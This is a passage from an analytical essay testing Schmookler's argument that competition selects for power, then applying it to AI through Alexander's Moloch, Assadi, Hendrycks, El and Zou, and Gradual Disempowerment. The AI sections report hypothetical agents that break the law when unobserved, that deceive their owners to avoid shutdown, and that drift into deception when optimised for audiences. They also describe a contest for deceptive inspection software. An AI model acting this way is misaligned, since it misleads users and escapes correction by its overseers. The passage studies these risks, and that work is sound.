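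Other neighbouring societies have avoided war with each other. Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021) call clusters of such societies peace systems in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*. They found 16 in the ethnographic and historical record, including the peoples of Brazil's upper Xingu River, the Iroquois Confederacy and the Nordic countries, and compared them with 30 other cases. The peace systems scored higher on shared identity, ties between groups, dependence on one another, and leadership for peace. They also had stronger norms, rituals and myths that discouraged war. In a machine-learning analysis, norms, rituals and values best predicted whether a case was a peace system.

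These cases show that neighbours can live together for long periods without fighting, which Schmookler never denied. They don't show that the norms caused the peace, since a long peace could also produce such norms. Peace inside a system is also little evidence of peace with outsiders. The Iroquois nations kept peace among themselves and fought many of their neighbours, so their unity also gave them military strength, as an alliance against an aggressor might do for peaceful tribes.

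The parable is about survival, which this comparison did not measure. To test it, researchers would have to track peace systems over centuries to see whether they disappeared more often than warlike societies in similar places, especially after a strong aggressor arrived.

### Does selection explain anything new?

The political scientist Samuel Bagg raises a different doubt in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* He thinks that even if every social practice survived because it was well adapted to its surroundings, knowing this would rarely help social scientists. A practice can spread for too many different reasons, and nobody can run experiments that assign religions or social norms to people at random. People have also lived with these practices and written about them, so they have usually thought of the likely explanations already, as historians did when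 they saw, without using Darwin's ideas, that riding helped the Mongols conquer much of Asia.

Schmookler avoids part of this criticism because he identifies one pressure and its direction. But the best evidence for his theory concerns the spread of farming and weapons, and Bagg considers it obvious that peoples with better farms and weapons tend to prevail.

Bagg's discussion of business suggests where selection might explain more. Everyone understands why a company buys a more efficient machine. But a company can succeed because of a feature of its organisation that nobody has noticed, and that feature will spread as the company grows and others copy the company. Iron swords in the parable are like the machine, since any king could see why he wanted them. We would learn far more if we found that a religion spread because it made people obedient, or a way of raising children because it produced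 hard workers, when nobody had adopted it for that reason. Schmookler thinks selection has shaped culture and character in this way, but he supports this with examples and quotations, and the Seshat studies of weapons and states don't test it.

The researchers best placed to test Schmookler's argument study cultural evolution, but they have paid little attention to power. Their field applies methods from evolutionary biology to human culture. In *Power and cultural evolution*, the philosopher Martina Valković (2026) finds the concept of power "virtually absent" from cultural evolutionary theory. Its nearest equivalents are dominance, which is status won through force or threats, and prestige, which is status that people freely give to those they admire. Both concern the rank of individuals, so they do little to explain why one society must copy another. Valković bases her finding on a close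 reading of leading authors, not a survey of the whole field. Turchin's work is a partial exception, since data on weapons capture something about power between societies.

Valković also shows that a simple definition of power can leave out a lot. The political scientist Robert Dahl described power as getting people to do what they otherwise would not do, which is close to Schmookler's definition. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful can also prevent disputes from arising by controlling which issues come up for decision. Between societies, a strong state might do this by writing the rules of trade so that weaker states cannot raise their complaints. It could reshape those states without a battle or even a threat, and a databank of weapons and fortifications would contain little evidence of this.

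## How has the argument been applied to AI, and does it carry over?

Several writers on AI reason much as Schmookler did and reach a similar conclusion, but they cite other sources, and these citations are not evidence that they borrowed from him. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, comes closest to the parable. His reference list includes the blogger Scott Alexander, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, but not Schmookler. Batu El and James Zou named an experiment with language models *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* used their bibliography to trace the title to Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and much of his picture of the future from Bostrom and Hanson. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist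 Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

### Moloch

Alexander's essay gives examples of what he calls multipolar traps, situations in which competitors each act sensibly but together produce a result that none of them wants. He names the force that seems to drive these traps Moloch. He doesn't believe Moloch exists, but he thinks that imagining such a being makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge.

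In a trap, people competing for something, such as profit or votes, find that they can get more of it by giving up something else they care about. Those who do so get ahead, and the rest must follow or drop out. Once everyone has followed, nobody is ahead, and the thing they gave up is gone. In one of Alexander's examples, rats settle an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One sect then abandons art to forage more, fewer of its members starve, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

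Alexander's traps don't need an aggressor. No rat attacks the artists, just as nobody conquers Schmookler's Iowa farmer. But when Alexander turns to rival societies, his list of outcomes resembles Schmookler's. A community that isolates itself to live by its own values still faces outside competition. It can lose and disappear, start competing, or spend more and more of its resources on staying isolated.

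Some of his traps involve no selection. He imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses. They all hate the rule but obey it because they fear one another. They could escape by agreeing on a day to stop, because once everyone had stopped, nobody would gain by starting again. Schmookler's tribes have a harder problem, because if they all disarm on the same day, a tribe that secretly keeps its weapons can conquer the rest.

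Alexander also asks why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people value. He credits spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need for companies and politicians to please customers and voters. He expects technology to weaken most of these restraints. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't treat its pickers too badly while it needs them, but it would no longer need them if a machine could pick the coffee.

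Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. This is a good reply for traps within a society, where a little goodwill can have a large effect. Scientists who praise careful colleagues and shun careless ones, for example, can raise standards while giving up almost nothing themselves. The reply is weaker against the parable, in which a single ambitious tribe is enough to trap the rest. Alexander's argument also requires competition so intense that nobody can keep anything that doesn't help them win and still survive, yet plenty of companies waste money for decades without failing.

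The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the Moloch story also leaves open how much of a disadvantage goodness is, how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate, and where the actual economy would go if nobody steered it.

Alexander's solution is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He thinks it might improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every rival and can permanently suppress competition. If it shared human values, it could protect them as "a Gardener over the entire universe". Carlsmith equates this with Bostrom's "singleton", a world order coordinated enough to avoid multipolar traps. Alexander admits that perfect coordination under one ruler risks another Stalin, and Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is willing to accept much of that risk.

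Schmookler, who wanted every possible safeguard against people's own protectors, would have found this hard to accept. Somebody also has to build the Gardener, and if several groups are racing to do it, Alexander's argument implies that they will sacrifice the time needed to make sure it has the right values.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi considers a wider range of ways out. He calls a future evolutionary if competition has pushed the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election, doesn't count. He gives the spread of farming as a past example. For the future, he imagines digital minds that can copy themselves and alter the copies to work harder. In an extreme version from Bostrom, they lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

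A world government could prevent this by banning practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. It might form by agreement or by conquest, but it would also have to last. Assadi points out that even a million years of world government would be a small fraction of the time before Earth stops supporting life.

Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots and assigned them by lot. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. States find such bargains harder because they hide their strength and can't commit to keeping promises. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 percent of the disputed land instead of fighting. The land makes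 that country stronger, and it can then demand more.

Better technology could help. For example, rivals might jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but they would have to trust the machines. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write inspection software that looked correct but would wrongly identify other objects as nuclear warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

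The third condition, strong defensive advantage, would let a group ignore its competitors. Some Andaman Islanders kept foraging for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may separate groups of galaxies so completely that the inhabitants of one can't threaten those of another.

Assadi uses these conditions to set a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, that chance is at least the chance that all three are absent. He leaves readers to choose the probabilities. Suppose a reader gives world government a 40 percent chance, strong coordination a 30 percent chance if there is no world government, and strong defensive advantage a 20 percent chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8,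 or about 34 percent. The chance of an evolutionary future could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to steer the future. If there is also a 20 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first, the lower bound falls to about 27 percent.

The formula is most useful for showing how confident an optimist has to be. To lower the bound to 5 percent, they must be 95 percent sure of one condition, or about 63 percent sure of each in turn.

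The bound depends on the assumption that competition always wins when nothing stops it. Assadi himself mentions an apparent counterexample. Many countries carry on despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. He replies that technology has been changing too fast for selection to take full effect, since the best institutions for one period are out of date in the next. If progress slows, selection may catch up. By this reasoning, rapid progress in AI could delay selection for a while, unless the digital minds it produces evolve faster still.

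He also sees ways for AI to help people choose their future. An AI system doesn't have to age or die, so it could preserve a society's values across generations, though these would be the values of whoever set its goals. Its operators could reset it if its goals drifted.

### Do AI systems evolve?

When Schmookler's argument is applied to AI, the competitors could be the companies and states that build AI, or the AI systems themselves. The difference matters because a company can thrive while the systems it sells change into something its founders never wanted.

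Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, focuses mainly on the AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection may come to dominate their development, and that it tends to favour selfishness. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems appear to meet all three, since they differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and users adopt some more widely than others. Selection of this kind doesn't require biological reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and built its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

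He imagines companies giving AI agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a careless one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better and others copy it. Companies also stop paying people to check the agents' work once the agents have gone months without a visible mistake. Even if some developers build AI that cares about people, he expects less scrupulous systems to outcompete it.

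Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A program that takes someone's job is often selfish by this definition. Such a program is very different from one that deceives its owners to avoid being switched off, and Hendrycks's conclusion depends on selection leading from the first kind to the second.

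In an invented example, half of a population of AI agents always obey the law, and the other half obey it only when someone might notice. Users copy the lax agents 1.2 times as often, so lax agents make up 55 percent of the population after one round of copying and 86 percent after ten. If developers found and corrected one in twelve lax agents each round, the lax share would stay at half. Correcting one in six would eventually eliminate them. A modest effort can therefore offset the selection for lax agents, if developers can recognise them and want to fix them.

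In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar point without numbers. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but say these are only a minimum, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI developers copy good ideas from rival product lines and redesign whole systems on purpose, whereas classic natural selection works through small variations that pass from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility, so even intense competition among breeders need not produce aggressive animals.

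Boudry and Friederich concede that Hendrycks would be right about AI that went "feral", because superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. They also set aside a separate argument, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. That argument doesn't depend on evolution, so domestication doesn't answer it.

Domestication also selects only for traits that breeders want and can see. People have bred fighting dogs as well as lapdogs, and an army may not want a docile AI. Hendrycks notes that an AI system may spread because it looks useful when it isn't.

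### Training models to win audiences

El and Zou's experiment is relevant to what breeders can see. They optimised language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to win over simulated audiences in three settings. Language Log reprinted the abstract, which gives the results.

| Setting | Competitive gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
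| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so the largest may have started from a small base. Still, selecting for approval made the models less honest without anyone intending it, which is a problem for the domestication argument wherever users reward something they can't check.

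The experiment is much less relevant to rivalry between societies, because it had no aggressor and a model that lost an audience lost nothing else. It also doesn't show that an honest seller would go out of business. A 6.3 percent gain in sales might ruin competitors in a business with thin margins but hardly matter in another. A company with no rivals might get similar results by training a model to maximise sales, in which case the cause would be the training target rather than competition.

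### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less leverage over institutions, even if no AI rebels. Votes and consumer choices may also count for less. These losses can reinforce one another, since those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture.

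If AI replaced people as workers and soldiers, they would be in the position of Schmookler's dairy cow once the farmer has a cheaper source of milk. But usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. Governments pay pensions to citizens who will never work or fight again, because those citizens vote, the law requires it, and younger people care about them. A country made rich by AI could do the same for everyone.

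Whether a country could keep paying these pensions depends on its rivals. If countries compete hard, those that spend heavily on people who add nothing to their strength may fall behind those that don't, and selection for power would gradually eliminate the pensions. If competition is weak, or AI makes countries so rich that the cost is trivial, the pensions could last. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore most worrying when combined with something like the parable.

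### Companies and states

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He judged in June 2026 that neither was meaningfully regulated and that only financial and physical limits held them back.

The parable fits AI companies loosely. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, sell itself to a rival, retreat to a niche or copy the leader, and these look like Schmookler's four outcomes. But bankruptcy is less severe than the destruction of a tribe, because the staff survive and can look for other jobs. Companies are also subject to a government that can impose the same rule on all of them at once, which is what Schmookler's Iowa farmers needed.

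States have no such authority above them, and they could lose far more. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent. If AI brought a similar jump to a country that already had 15 percent, that country might end up with 95 percent and be able to conquer everyone else. But several countries might grow faster at the same time, and a poor country can protect itself with weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery within range of Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

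The race between states also gives a government a reason not to slow its own companies while a rival state presses ahead, so it may restrain them less than it could.

Ferguson wrote that the US government had resisted initiatives by American states and passed responsibility for AI to Congress. He also saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI, which might have given governments more room to slow their own companies.

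AI companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law may prohibit this. In the parable, no law forbids tribes to make peace. Governments restrict agreements between rival companies because they often raise prices or limit choice, so the race among AI companies is partly the result of deliberate policy. Lawmakers could make an exception for safety. An exception in American law would let American companies agree to slow down, but it would not bind a developer in China.
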